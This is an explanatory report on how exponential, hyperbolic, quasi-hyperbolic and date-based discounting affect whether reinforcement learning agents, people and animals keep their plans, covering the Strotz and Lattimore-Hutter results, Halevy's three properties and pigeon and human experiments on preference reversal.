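# Conflict over time within a single reward: hyperbolic discounting and reinforcement learning agents

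## What is discounting, and how could an agent with one kind of reward be in conflict with itself?

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer the wait for it. Economists use it to describe how people save and spend, psychologists to describe how people and animals choose between a small reward soon and a bigger one later, and computer scientists to train software agents. If the weight falls in certain ways as the wait grows, an agent can make a plan on Monday and drop it on Thursday, although it has learned nothing new and still values the same things. The psychiatrist George Ainslie based a theory of temptation and willpower on this fact, and artificial intelligence researchers have since built agents that discount in such ways.

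### How an agent scores the future

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and enters a new state. For example, a delivery robot's state might consist of its position and battery charge, and it might earn 1 for each parcel it delivers and lose 3 whenever its battery runs flat. Its designers have put two very different things, deliveries and flat batteries, on one scale, and the robot has no other measure of success. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, such as "go to the charger if the battery is below 20%; otherwise deliver".

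Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that is t steps away, with d(0) = 1 for the reward that the present action brings at once. The usual choice is exponential discounting (many authors call it geometric):

d(t) = γ^t

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a constant between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90 per cent as much, and the weight takes a hundred steps to fall to 37 per cent. The value of an action, or its Q-value, is the expected sum of all rewards after that action, each multiplied by its weight, given the policy the agent follows from then on.

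The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions that 1 − γ can be interpreted as the agent's probability of dying at each step, if the agent does not care what happens after its death. An agent with γ = 0.99 then has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step and lives for 100 steps on average.

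Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, however. With γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the horizon is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 steps for γ = 0.99.

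Agents with different values of γ can have different best policies. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork where the right-hand branch yields rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn. The value of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9. A very short-sighted agent gives the gain little weight, and a very far-sighted one gives the later loss almost as much weight as the gain. Both turn left, and only agents with an intermediate γ turn right.

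Values also obey a recursion on which nearly all of reinforcement learning rests, the Bellman equation. In words: the value of an action is the reward it brings now, plus γ times the expected value of what the agent does next. In symbols, with s for the present state, a for the action, r for the reward, s′ for the next state, π for the policy and E for the average over the states that might come next:

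Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

For the best possible policy, π(s′) is the action with the highest value in s′. To see why the recursion works, suppose the coming rewards are 1, 2 and 4, with γ = 0.9. Their discounted sum is 1 + 1.8 + 3.24 = 6.04. The recursion gives the same result, since the rewards after the first are worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 at the next step, and 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04. The agent will also compute 5.6 when it reaches that step. It can use tomorrow's evaluation to compute today's because each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor.

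### What the discount factor is for

In economics, the discount factor describes a person's time preference. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, start from the textbook case of a consumer who lives for two periods and maximises the utility of consumption now plus the discount factor times the utility of consumption later. Economists also let the factor differ between people. Benthall and Lujan describe a well-known model, designed to match the extreme concentration of wealth in the data, in which more patient households accumulate more assets. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, economists try to recover preferences from data, while engineers take the objective as given and look for the policy that serves it best, although both solve the Bellman equation.

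According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), economists adopted the exponential form of discounting because it was tractable, although it follows from neither rationality nor observed behaviour. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

In reinforcement learning, γ is mostly a setting that the designer chooses. A γ below 1 keeps sums finite. Without it, a robot that earns 1 per step forever and a robot that earns 2 per step forever both collect an infinite total, so their totals can't show which did better. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20. A γ below 1 also helps algorithms learn the values. They typically start with poor guesses and apply the Bellman equation to them repeatedly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below 1 makes this operation a contraction, meaning each full pass shrinks the largest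 error at least by the factor γ. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction takes 22 passes with γ = 0.9 and 230 with γ = 0.99, so the guarantee takes more computation when the agent is more patient.

Practitioners therefore tune γ much like other hyperparameters. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, ranks it among the most important settings and recommends starting at 0.99 and adjusting for each environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), in which a neural network learned to steer a search algorithm, reports that larger discount factors helped with long-horizon planning but made learning less stable. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), Tessler and Mannor worry about this practice. They write that researchers once regarded γ as part of the problem, and that lowering it for stability changes the problem,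 so the agent may do badly at the original task. A γ of 0.99 in a training script seldom reflects a considered judgment about how much the future matters.

### Impatience, news and the passage of time

The standard test of discounting offers a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. At step 0, an agent with a constant γ of 0.75 values the two at 42.2 and 34.8, so it picks the 100. At step 1 it values them at 56.3 and 46.4 and still picks the 100. This agent is impatient, since it gives up 10% more reward to avoid waiting one step, but it isn't in conflict with itself, because its choice never changes. Any constant γ below about 0.91 leads the agent to prefer the 100 at every step, and any constant γ above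 that leads it to prefer waiting for the 110 at every step.

Agents also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose an agent plans to wait for the 110 and then learns that the payer is about to go bankrupt. Taking the 100 is now better by the same standard that made waiting better before, and the agent could have planned from the beginning to wait unless the payer was failing. In reinforcement learning terms, the news has put the agent in a different state, and a policy specifies what to do in every state.

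In the remaining case, which is the subject here, an agent learns nothing new and its reward and the dates of its options stay the same, but its ranking of the options flips because the dates have come closer. Benthall and Lujan trace the point to the economist Robert Strotz, who showed in 1955 that the best plan today may stop looking best tomorrow even without new information. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate it with someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later takes $100 immediately over $110 the next day. The discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t), with t in days, can produce this reversal. It is an example of hyperbolic discounting, where the weight given to a reward falls steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones. At the start, the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $110 is worth 15.3, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the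 $110 only 91.7. A time-consistent agent would keep its plan unless it learned something new, so this agent is time-inconsistent.

### Weights on delays and weights on dates

Whether such a flip can happen depends on whether the agent weights rewards by their delay or by their date. With delay-based discounting, a reward's weight depends on how far it is from now, and the agent applies the weights afresh at each decision. For example, it might always count the next two steps in full and everything later as nothing. With date-based discounting, the agent assigns weights to calendar dates once and never resets them. For example, it might count everything up to step ten in full and everything after it as nothing. Lattimore and Hutter, who call the delay-based kind "sliding", give an example in which the difference is drastic.

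An agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize grows until it does. The prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent that counts the next two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 a step later, and decides to wait one step. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and again decides to wait one step. This repeats at every step, so it never collects the prize. An agent with the date-based rule plans from the start to collect at step ten, does so, and receives 10/11. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 also follows its original plan, which is to collect 3/4 at the third step.

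The agent that never collects its reward always prefers to wait a little longer, so it is hardly impatient. Inconsistency over time can look like procrastination as easily as it can look like grabbing a reward too soon.

Date-based weights also have a drawback, because someone has to know the relevant dates in advance, and an agent of unknown lifespan can't. Exponential discounting removes the need to choose between the two systems, because restarting the clock multiplies all its weights by the same number and so doesn't change any ranking.

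### Two meanings of "reversal"

Researchers use "preference reversal" for two different observations, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), an experimental study in economics, distinguishes them as static and dynamic reversals. This report uses the terms reversal across delays and reversal over time.

An experimenter can find a reversal across delays in one session by asking a person to choose between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and also between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. The preference reverses if the person takes the $100 in the first pair but waits for the $110 in the second, even though the payments in each pair are one day apart. Halevy points out that this is not inconsistent in itself, because the person has stated preferences about two different pairs of payments on the same day.

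Observing a preference reversal over time requires two sessions. The experimenter asks today about the payments on days 30 and 31, then asks about the same two payments again on day 30. If the person's ranking has flipped, and nothing relevant has happened in the meantime, their earlier and later preferences conflict.

Predicting from today's choices that someone will later change their mind requires an assumption that Halevy calls time invariance. Under this assumption, which describes delay-based discounting, the person evaluates payments by "stopwatch time", counted from the moment of choice, and does so in the same way every day. Someone who today would wait in the distant pair but take the earlier payment in the near pair will then also take the earlier payment when day 30 comes, because the distant pair has become the near pair. Without time invariance, the inference fails. The philosopher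 Wolfgang Schwarz describes a person who has a particular preference about having wine on day 10. Her preferences depend on the date, so they do not carry over to other equally spaced pairs of days, yet she and her later self agree about day 10. Millner (2018) makes the general point that preferences can be time-consistent without being time-invariant.

An experiment in which people answer all the questions on one day measures whether their preferences reverse when the delays change. The results are evidence that preferences reverse as time passes only if people discount a given delay in the same way whenever they choose.

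### Conflict without competing goods

Most inner conflicts that come to mind involve more than one thing worth having. A person torn between money and leisure, or between comfort and keeping a promise, has to give up some of one for the other. An agent with only one kind of reward can't be torn in this way, because at any given moment it values every course of action on the same scale, and either one has the highest value or several tie. Such an agent can be in conflict only with itself at another time, if it ranks the same rewards, due at the same dates, in the opposite order.

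Gan and colleagues build their mathematics on this picture. They treat every time step as a separate player with its own discount factor, and analyse the agent's life as a game against its future selves. This model leaves open whether a single agent with shifting rankings is in conflict with itself or merely prefers different things at different times. An agent trained with a single fixed γ, as most reinforcement learning agents are, may be immune to the problem, because its rankings of dated rewards should not change as the dates approach. Whether such training is enough to rule out the conflict depends on what it actually fixes in the agent.

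## Why does only an exponential curve keep an agent's preferences fixed?

Suppose an agent can have either 10 units of reward on day 10 or 16 units on day 13, and learns nothing in the meantime that bears on the choice. The table shows how three agents, which all weight a reward by its delay, value the two options on four different days. Each cell gives the value of the 10 units, then the value of the 16 units.

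| Day of evaluation | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 3.49 and 4.07 | 1.07 and 0.88 | 2.86 and 3.76 |
| Day 5 | 5.90 and 6.89 | 3.28 and 2.68 | 4.44 and 5.33 |
| Day 9 | 9.00 and 10.50 | 8.00 and 6.55 | 8.00 and 8.00 |
| Day 10 | 10.00 and 11.66 | 10.00 and 8.19 | 10.00 and 9.14 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 prefers the reward of 16 on every day, and the agent with γ = 0.8 prefers the reward of 10 on every day. The hyperbolic agent plans on day 0 to wait for the 16. By day 9 it is indifferent between the two, and on day 10 it takes the 10.

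The agent prefers the later reward of 16 when the ratio of its weight to the sooner reward's weight is above 10/16, or 0.625. For an exponential agent, this ratio is γ³ every day, because the rewards are always three days apart. It is 0.729 for γ = 0.9 and 0.512 for γ = 0.8, and it equals 0.625 when γ is about 0.855. For the hyperbolic agent, the ratio falls from 0.824 on day 0, when the delays are 10 and 13 days, to 0.625 on day 9, when they are 1 and 4 days, and to 0.571 on day 10.

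All the values rise as the rewards come closer. An exponential agent's two values grow by the same percentage each day, so neither can overtake the other. Between day 9 and day 10, the hyperbolic agent's value for the reward of 10 rises by 25 per cent, but its value for the reward of 16 rises by only 14 per cent.

A hyperbolic agent doesn't reverse every choice. With k = 0.25, it abandons a plan to wait only if the later reward is between about 12.1 and 17.5 units. If the later reward is smaller, the agent prefers the 10 from the start, and if it is larger, the agent still wants to wait on day 10. When the later reward is 16, an agent with a flatter curve (k below 0.2) sticks to its plan to wait. With a higher k it abandons the plan, and the higher k is, the sooner it switches, though never before day 5.

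### The proof

Among delay-based discount curves, only exponential ones prevent preference reversals whatever rewards the agent is offered.

Take a reward x on one day and a larger reward y on the next day. When x is t days away, the agent prefers to wait for y if y · d(t+1) is greater than x · d(t), which is the same as

d(t+1)/d(t) > x/y

The left side is the factor by which one extra day of delay reduces a reward's weight, starting from a delay of t days. As time passes, t falls to zero while x/y stays the same, so the agent's ranking is stable only if the left side never crosses x/y.

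Suppose this factor differs between two delays. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, choose x/y halfway between the two factors. The agent then waits at one delay but not at the other, so its preference reverses. With the hyperbolic curve above, the factor is 0.929 at a delay of nine days and 0.8 at a delay of zero, and the halfway point is about 0.864. On day 0 the agent prefers 100 units on day 10, which it values at 28.6, to 86.4 units on day 9, which it values at 26.6. On day 9 it prefers the 86.4 units, because the 100 units are now worth only 80.

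An agent that never reverses its preferences must therefore have the same factor, γ, at every delay. Since d(0) = 1, this gives d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ · γ = γ², and in general d(t) = γ^t.

Conversely, an exponential curve does keep an agent's preferences fixed, even between plans with long streams of rewards, because restarting the agent's clock multiplies all its weights by the same number.

The result covers all possible choices, so an agent with another curve may never face one that makes its preferences change. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes them inconsistent in the same way as the agent that forever put off collecting its growing prize. They add that serious problems seem rare in practice, presumably because few games reward a player as that example does.

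### What Strotz claimed

The result goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a person deciding how fast to consume a fixed stock of goods. Under the person's best plan, one more unit would add the same discounted pleasure on any date. Strotz asked whether someone who reconsiders the plan later would still choose it.

Suppose a person has 100 units to spend over 1956, 1957 and 1958, and pleasure grows with the logarithm of the amount spent in a year. The best plan then divides the units in proportion to the discount weights. With a hyperbolic curve and k = 1 per year, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the person plans to spend 54.5, 27.3 and 18.2 units. In 1957 the person has 45.5 units left, and the weights of the two remaining years are 1 and 1/2. The best plan is now to spend 30.3 units in 1957 and leave 15.2 for 1958. The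 person has learned nothing new but spends 3 units more than planned. With an exponential curve and γ = 0.5, the plan for 1957 and 1958 is 28.6 and 14.3 units, and that plan is still best when 1957 comes.

Strotz showed that people confirm their plans at every later date if and only if their discount function is exponential, meaning that it falls at a constant proportional rate. He called this the "harmony case". In his illustration, a person gives 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether they are deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so they face the same decision about how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958.

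He then showed that the result also holds when pleasure at a given date depends on past consumption, on expected consumption or on the date itself, and when the person faces constraints of any complexity. The result requires that the present date affect the problem only by shifting the discount function along and by making past consumption a given.

Strotz wrote that his proof gave no reason why anyone should discount exponentially, and he suspected that most people are born with a discount function that overvalues the near future.

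### One penalty for everything that isn't immediate

Economists often replace the hyperbolic curve with one that is easier to handle. Benthall and Lujan credit the economist David Laibson, who introduced quasi-hyperbolic discounting in 1997. It is also called β-δ discounting, after the two symbols in economists' version of the formula. With γ in place of δ, the formula is

d(0) = 1, and d(t) = β · γ^t for every t of 1 or more

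where β is a number between 0 and 1. The first step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by βγ, and every further step multiplies it by γ. The curve is therefore exponential except for one extra drop between now and the next step. If β = 1 the drop disappears and the agent is an ordinary exponential one.

Suppose β = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, and an agent chooses between 10 units on day 10 and 16 units on day 13. On day 0 the penalty β applies to both rewards, which are worth 2.44 and 2.85, so the agent plans to wait for the 16 units. On day 9 they are worth 6.30 and 7.35, and it still plans to wait. On day 10 the penalty no longer applies to the 10 units, while the 16 units are worth 8.16, so the agent takes the 10.

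A quasi-hyperbolic agent never reverses its preference between two rewards while both are still in the future, because β multiplies both values and cancels out. It can reverse only when one of them becomes immediate, and in this example it does so if β is below about 0.857. The hyperbolic agent's preference shifts gradually, and with k = 1 it would already have reversed after day 6.

The length of a step also matters more than in the exponential case. A reward this evening counts as immediate if a step is a day, but not if a step is an hour. Two models with the same β but different step lengths therefore predict that the agent will give in at different times.

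### Any curve will do if it depends on the date

The proof assumed that the agent weights rewards by their delay. Strotz noted that the date itself could also matter. He wrote that the weight he gives to drinking champagne next September 26 might depend on how far away that day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday.

An agent could instead apply the same hyperbolic curve to dates, counted from day 0. The 10 units on day 10 then have a weight of 1/3.5 and a value of 2.86, and the 16 units on day 13 have a weight of 1/4.25 and a value of 3.76. These values are the same on day 10 as on day 0, so the agent doesn't reverse its preference and waits for the 16 units.

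*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* states that almost all types of discounting other than exponential do not produce time-consistent preferences. This is true when the discount depends on the delay until the reward, but infinitely many other curves keep preferences consistent when the discount depends on the date of the reward.

Lattimore and Hutter worked out in 2011 exactly which ones do. They let the agent use a different set of weights at each age, so that d_n(t) is the weight that it gives on day n to a reward on date t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each day n, there is a positive number α_n such that

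d_n(t) = α_n · d_0(t) for every date t from n onwards

In words, the agent's weights at any age must be proportional to the ones it started with. Proportional weights leave every ranking unchanged, as they do for the exponential agent. If the weights aren't proportional, the relative weight of some two dates has changed, and the halfway trick from the proof above gives a pair of rewards that the agent will rank differently at the start and at the later age.

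Strotz's result follows from this condition. If the weights depend only on delay, tomorrow's weights are today's weights shifted by one day. If the shifted weights must also be proportional to today's, each weight has to be a constant multiple of the one before it, which is exponential discounting.

The condition allows agents to become more patient with age. Lattimore and Hutter wanted their model to include such agents, since children plan a few months ahead while adults think about retirement. One of their examples is power discounting, which gives a reward on date t a weight of 1/t^β, with β greater than 1 (this β is unrelated to the quasi-hyperbolic penalty). With β = 2, the remaining weights at step 10 add up to about 10 times the weight of the present step, and at step 1,000 to about 1,000 times, so the agent's effective horizon roughly equals its age.

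On its first day, this agent prefers 10 units on day 10 to 16 units on day 13. It also prefers 16 units on day 113 to 10 units on day 110. It will hold both preferences until the rewards arrive.

A growing horizon helps an agent that has to learn about its environment. Lattimore and Hutter explain that an exponential agent choosing between options with unknown payoffs has no reason to explore beyond a certain amount, because the benefits of knowing more lie too far in the future. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which applies their classification to a planning program, favours power discounting because it combines time consistency with a growing horizon. However, an agent that uses power discounting has to keep track of its age, since it should respond to the same offer differently at different ages.

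Small departures from the condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as the value an agent loses, judged by its first set of weights, if it follows its changing preferences instead of its original best plan. They prove that this loss can't exceed the sum of the differences between each day's weights and the next day's, so rounding errors in an exponential curve don't matter much. The same bound covers a program that discounts exponentially but ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about half a per cent of the highest possible value if the program looks 50 steps ahead, but about a third if it looks only 10 ahead. Lattimore and Hutter also construct environments in which an agent loses nearly as much as the general bound allows.

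### Three properties, any two of which imply the third

Halevy separates three properties by what changes from one question to the next, though researchers often treat exponential discounting, stable preferences and consistent planning as the same thing.

- Stationarity: the agent's ranking stays the same if both payments move by the same number of days and the day of asking doesn't.
- Time invariance: the ranking stays the same if the payments and the day of asking all move by the same number of days.
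- Time consistency: the ranking stays the same if the day of asking moves and the payments don't.

A violation of stationarity is a reversal across delays, and a violation of time consistency is a reversal over time.

Suppose an agent chooses between 10 units and 16 units three days later in three situations. Its plan is the choice it makes on day 0 about payments on days 10 and 13. Its near choice is the one it makes on day 0 about payments on days 0 and 3. Its final choice is the one it makes on day 10 about payments on days 10 and 13. Stationarity makes the plan match the near choice, time invariance makes the near choice match the final choice, and time consistency makes the plan match the final choice. If any two of these matches hold, all three choices are the same, so the third match holds too. Halevy's proof applies the same reasoning to all amounts and dates.

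The next table gives four agents' answers, where "10" means the agent prefers the sooner payment and "16" the later one.

| Agent | Plan | Near choice | Final choice | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 16 | 16 | 16 | All three |
| Hyperbolic by delay, k = 0.25 | 16 | 10 | 10 | Time invariance |
| Hyperbolic by date, k = 0.25 | 16 | 10 | 16 | Time consistency |
| Exponential, with γ = 0.9 on day 0 and 0.8 on day 10 | 16 | 16 | 10 | Stationarity |

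No agent can lack just one of the properties, because the other two would imply it. The last agent in the table discounts exponentially at any given time, but it abandons its plan because its γ has changed. A person like this would look consistent in a single-day experiment. Halevy asked students all three kinds of question in an experiment that the next section describes.

The result also shows that exponential discounting does not follow just from the premise that a rational agent keeps its plans. Schwarz points out that keeping plans requires stationarity, and therefore exponential discounting, only if we also assume time invariance, which looks harmless but isn't. In his example, a person who wants wine on day 10 in particular keeps her plans without being stationary. He finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

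### When tomorrow's evaluation can serve today

The Bellman equation lets an agent compute today's values from tomorrow's. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, classify discount functions by whether they allow this. They write D(s, t) for the weight an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t, and distinguish two properties.

A discount function is multiplicative if D(s, t) = D(s, u) · D(u, t) for every time u between s and t, so that discounting a reward from t back to u and then from u back to s gives the same result as discounting it directly from t to s. A discount function is time-homogeneous, or delay-based, if D(s, t) depends only on the delay t − s.

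If a function has both properties, the weight for a delay of a + b steps is the weight for a steps times the weight for b steps. The weight for t steps is then the weight for one step raised to the power t, so the function is exponential. Ko and Huh show the same for continuous time, under mild conditions.

The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative. On day 0 it values the 16 units on day 13 at 3.76. If it instead discounted its day-10 value of 9.14 by ten days, it would get 2.61. It values the 10 units at 2.86, so the 16 units are better by the first calculation and worse by the second. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has the same problem. Ko and Huh conclude that the Bellman equation does not hold for such agents, and they propose a training method that does not use it.

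Functions that are multiplicative but not time-homogeneous keep the recursion, so the agent can still work backwards from tomorrow's values, but the factor it applies may differ from one date to the next. These functions are the date-based curves that meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition, rescaled so that an immediate reward always has a weight of 1. The agent's best action then depends on the date as well as its situation, and Ko and Huh note that standard methods for finding one unchanging policy no longer apply.

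Functions with neither property lose both the recursion and the unchanging policy. The agent whose γ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on day 10 is an example if, until that day, it discounts the whole future at 0.9. It plans to wait for the 16 units and then takes the 10. A second agent knows from the start that a reward's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each day up to day 10 and by 0.8 for each day after that. On day 0 it values the two rewards at 3.49 and 2.86, so it plans to take the 10 and does. Both agents use a γ of 0.8 on day 10, but only the second keeps its plan, because its original weights included the change.

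## Do people and animals change their minds as a reward draws near?

Any delay-based discount curve other than the exponential can make an agent abandon its plans, but only experiments can show whether people and animals have such curves. Experimenters cannot observe a discount curve directly, so they look for pairs of options between which a person or animal is indifferent. In such a pair, the difference in delay exactly offsets the difference in size.

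### How to measure a discount curve

The psychologist James Mazur introduced the usual method for animals, the adjusting-delay procedure, in 1987. A hungry pigeon faces two lit keys. A peck on one brings 2 seconds of access to grain after a fixed delay, and a peck on the other brings 6 seconds of access after a delay that changes during the experiment. Trials come in blocks of four. In two of them only one key works, so that the pigeon experiences both options, and in the other two it chooses freely. The delay to the larger reward grows by a second if the pigeon picks that reward both times, shrinks by a second if it picks the smaller one both times, and otherwise stays the same. After many sessions the delay settles around the indifference point, where the pigeon picks both keys about equally often. Mazur then set a new fixed delay and started again.

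Other researchers have used the procedure with rats (*Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task*) and starlings (*Developmental telomere attrition predicts impulsive decision-making in adult starlings*). The starlings chose between one food pellet after 1 second and five pellets after an adjustable delay.

Mazur fitted the indifference points with the formula

V = A/(1 + kD)

where V is the present value of a reward, A its amount, D its delay and k a constant that is larger for more impatient animals. This is the hyperbolic discount function from the earlier sections, multiplied by the amount.

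Any single indifference point fits both a hyperbola and an exponential curve, since each has a constant that can be set to match it, so telling them apart takes a series of points. Suppose the pigeon values grain in proportion to feeding time, and call the fixed delay s and the adjustable delay a. If the pigeon discounts hyperbolically, it is indifferent when 2/(1 + ks) = 6/(1 + ka), so a = 3s + 2/k. With k = 1 per second, it will wait up to 2 seconds for the larger reward when the smaller one is immediate, and up to 32 seconds when the smaller one is 10 seconds away. A pigeon that discounts exponentially accepts the same extra wait whatever the fixed delay, so if it waits 2 seconds in the first case, it waits only 12 in the second. Plotted against the fixed delay, the indifference points form a line with a slope of 1 for exponential discounting and 3, the ratio of the rewards, for hyperbolic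 discounting. Mazur's pigeons produced lines steeper than 1.

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* applied the same test to a simulated agent choosing between two levers. The indifference point was the delay at which the agent chose both levers equally often over 300 trials. The slope again matched the ratio of the rewards.

With people, experimenters usually hold the delays fixed and adjust an amount of money. In *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers*, participants chose between an imaginary $8,000 in a month and $4,000 now. Those who chose to wait then saw an offer of $6,000 now, and those who chose the immediate money saw $2,000 now. Each adjustment was half the previous one, so eight choices narrowed the indifference point to a small range. The experimenters repeated this for delays of six months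 and one, two and four years. The longest delays best distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting. If someone is indifferent between $5,000 now and $8,000 in a year, a hyperbolic discounter should accept about $2,350 now in place of $8,000 in four years, while an exponential discounter should accept about $1,220.

Hyperbolas fit many such data sets well. In *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, Mazur found that a hyperbolic equation described pigeons' choices between one delayed reward and a series of rewards at irregular times, and that delay had similar effects when he adjusted the amount of food. In *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, Mazur and Biondi compared the two curves in both species with several pairs of amounts. In all of these studies, the experimenters measure a curve and predict a reversal from it, while other experiments test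 for the reversal directly.

### Pigeons that switch

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, let six pigeons choose between 2 seconds of food after a delay of D seconds and 4 seconds of food after D + 4 seconds. They first set D to 0.01 seconds, then to values between 2 and 12 seconds, in increasing order for three birds and decreasing order for the other three, and finally back to 0.01. Each bird had 40 to 45 trials a day, and the experiment ran for 320 sessions over 11 months, so the birds had weeks to settle into a preference at each delay.

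The two meals were always 4 seconds apart, so a pigeon that discounted exponentially would have made the same choice however long the delay before the smaller meal. All six pigeons preferred the smaller meal when that delay was only 0.01 seconds, and all six switched to the larger one at some delay between 0.01 and 8 seconds. When the delay went back to 0.01 seconds, four of them returned to the smaller meal on nearly every trial, and the other two kept choosing the larger meal every time.

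Green, Fisher and colleagues (1981), in *Preference reversal and self control*, found the same kind of switch in pigeons at about the same time. Ainslie (2015), reviewing this research, reports that other nonhuman animals switch too.

Ainslie and Herrnstein found that birds' preferences reversed across delays, but they didn't let a bird choose again between the same two meals as the meals drew closer. We therefore have to assume time invariance to infer that a bird would change its mind during a trial. This assumption is reasonable for a bird that faces the same situation thousands of times, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. The two birds that never switched back chose differently when they faced the original choice again months later, perhaps because they had formed a habit or learned to wait.

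Every trial in this experiment lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird pecked, so a bird couldn't get to its next meal sooner by choosing the smaller one. Many animal experiments include a similar waiting period after the food. In 2013, Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden found that monkeys responded to the wait after a reward but greatly underestimated it. When the experimenters made the wait more noticeable, the monkeys chose the larger, later reward more often. The researchers concluded that such tasks may not measure discounting at all.

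Suppose an animal wants as much food per second as possible but treats the wait after a meal as if it lasted only c seconds. Ignoring the time spent eating, it will rank a meal of size A after a delay D by A/(c + D), which gives the same ranking as Mazur's formula with k = 1/c. Its choices would then fit a hyperbola because it misjudges time, even though it values all food equally, whenever it comes. It would still switch to the smaller meal as both came closer, as pigeons do. A good fit to a hyperbola therefore doesn't show that an animal values later food less.

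### People who answer on a single day

Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered people pairs of delayed rewards and varied the delay to both. As the delays shrank, 34 of their 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) found the same switch with sums of money due after weeks, months or years.

Whether people switch also depends on the kind of reward and the timescale. Ainslie mentions that people did not switch when experimenters paid them small amounts of money during a session, but did when the reward was relief from a loud noise. This makes sense if people can't spend the money until they leave the laboratory but enjoy the quiet immediately.

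These experiments with money compare near and distant pairs of rewards, so they too show only reversals across delays. Almost everyone in Kirby and Herrnstein's experiment made such reversals, but far fewer people reverse over time, at least for money.

### Asking the same people twice

Halevy ran the experiment that can answer this, with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They attended a tutorial every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. Each student chose between $100 immediately and a sum between $99 and $110 a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and the same range of sums in five weeks. Four weeks later, the students chose again between $100 immediately and the same range of sums a week after that. They answered similar questions about $10. Halevy could then compare the amount at which each student began to prefer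 waiting across the three situations.

The students knew they would choose again, and a coin toss decided whether their earlier or later choice counted. So someone might have given the same answer twice to reduce the risk. Halevy ran a second version in which he told students only that there would be another part, and paid them by their later choices. The results were very similar. The analysis covers 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second.

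At least half of the students were time-consistent. Only three quarters of these had stationary preferences, meaning they made the same choice in the near and the distant pair on the first day. About half of the time-inconsistent students also had stationary preferences.

To see how this affects the usual one-day test, suppose that exactly half of 100 students are time-consistent. About 37 of the 100 then reverse across delays on the first day, but 12 of these stick to their plan anyway. The other 63 look consistent on the first day, but 25 of them change their minds later. The one-day test would therefore misclassify about a third of the people it flags as inconsistent and two fifths of those it clears.

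Some of the inconsistency may just be noise. Halevy's definitions require equal switching points, so a student whose answer drifts by a dollar in four weeks fails the test of time consistency. He also suggests that a student may have expected to have plenty of money in week four, then found herself short and wanted the $100 right away. She would be time-inconsistent because her circumstances changed unexpectedly, even if she discounted exponentially. Halevy also thinks that students may treat every future payment as slightly uncertain and only an immediate one as certain, which could make them reverse their choices across delays but still keep their plans. Neither of these two explanations fully accounts for the gap.

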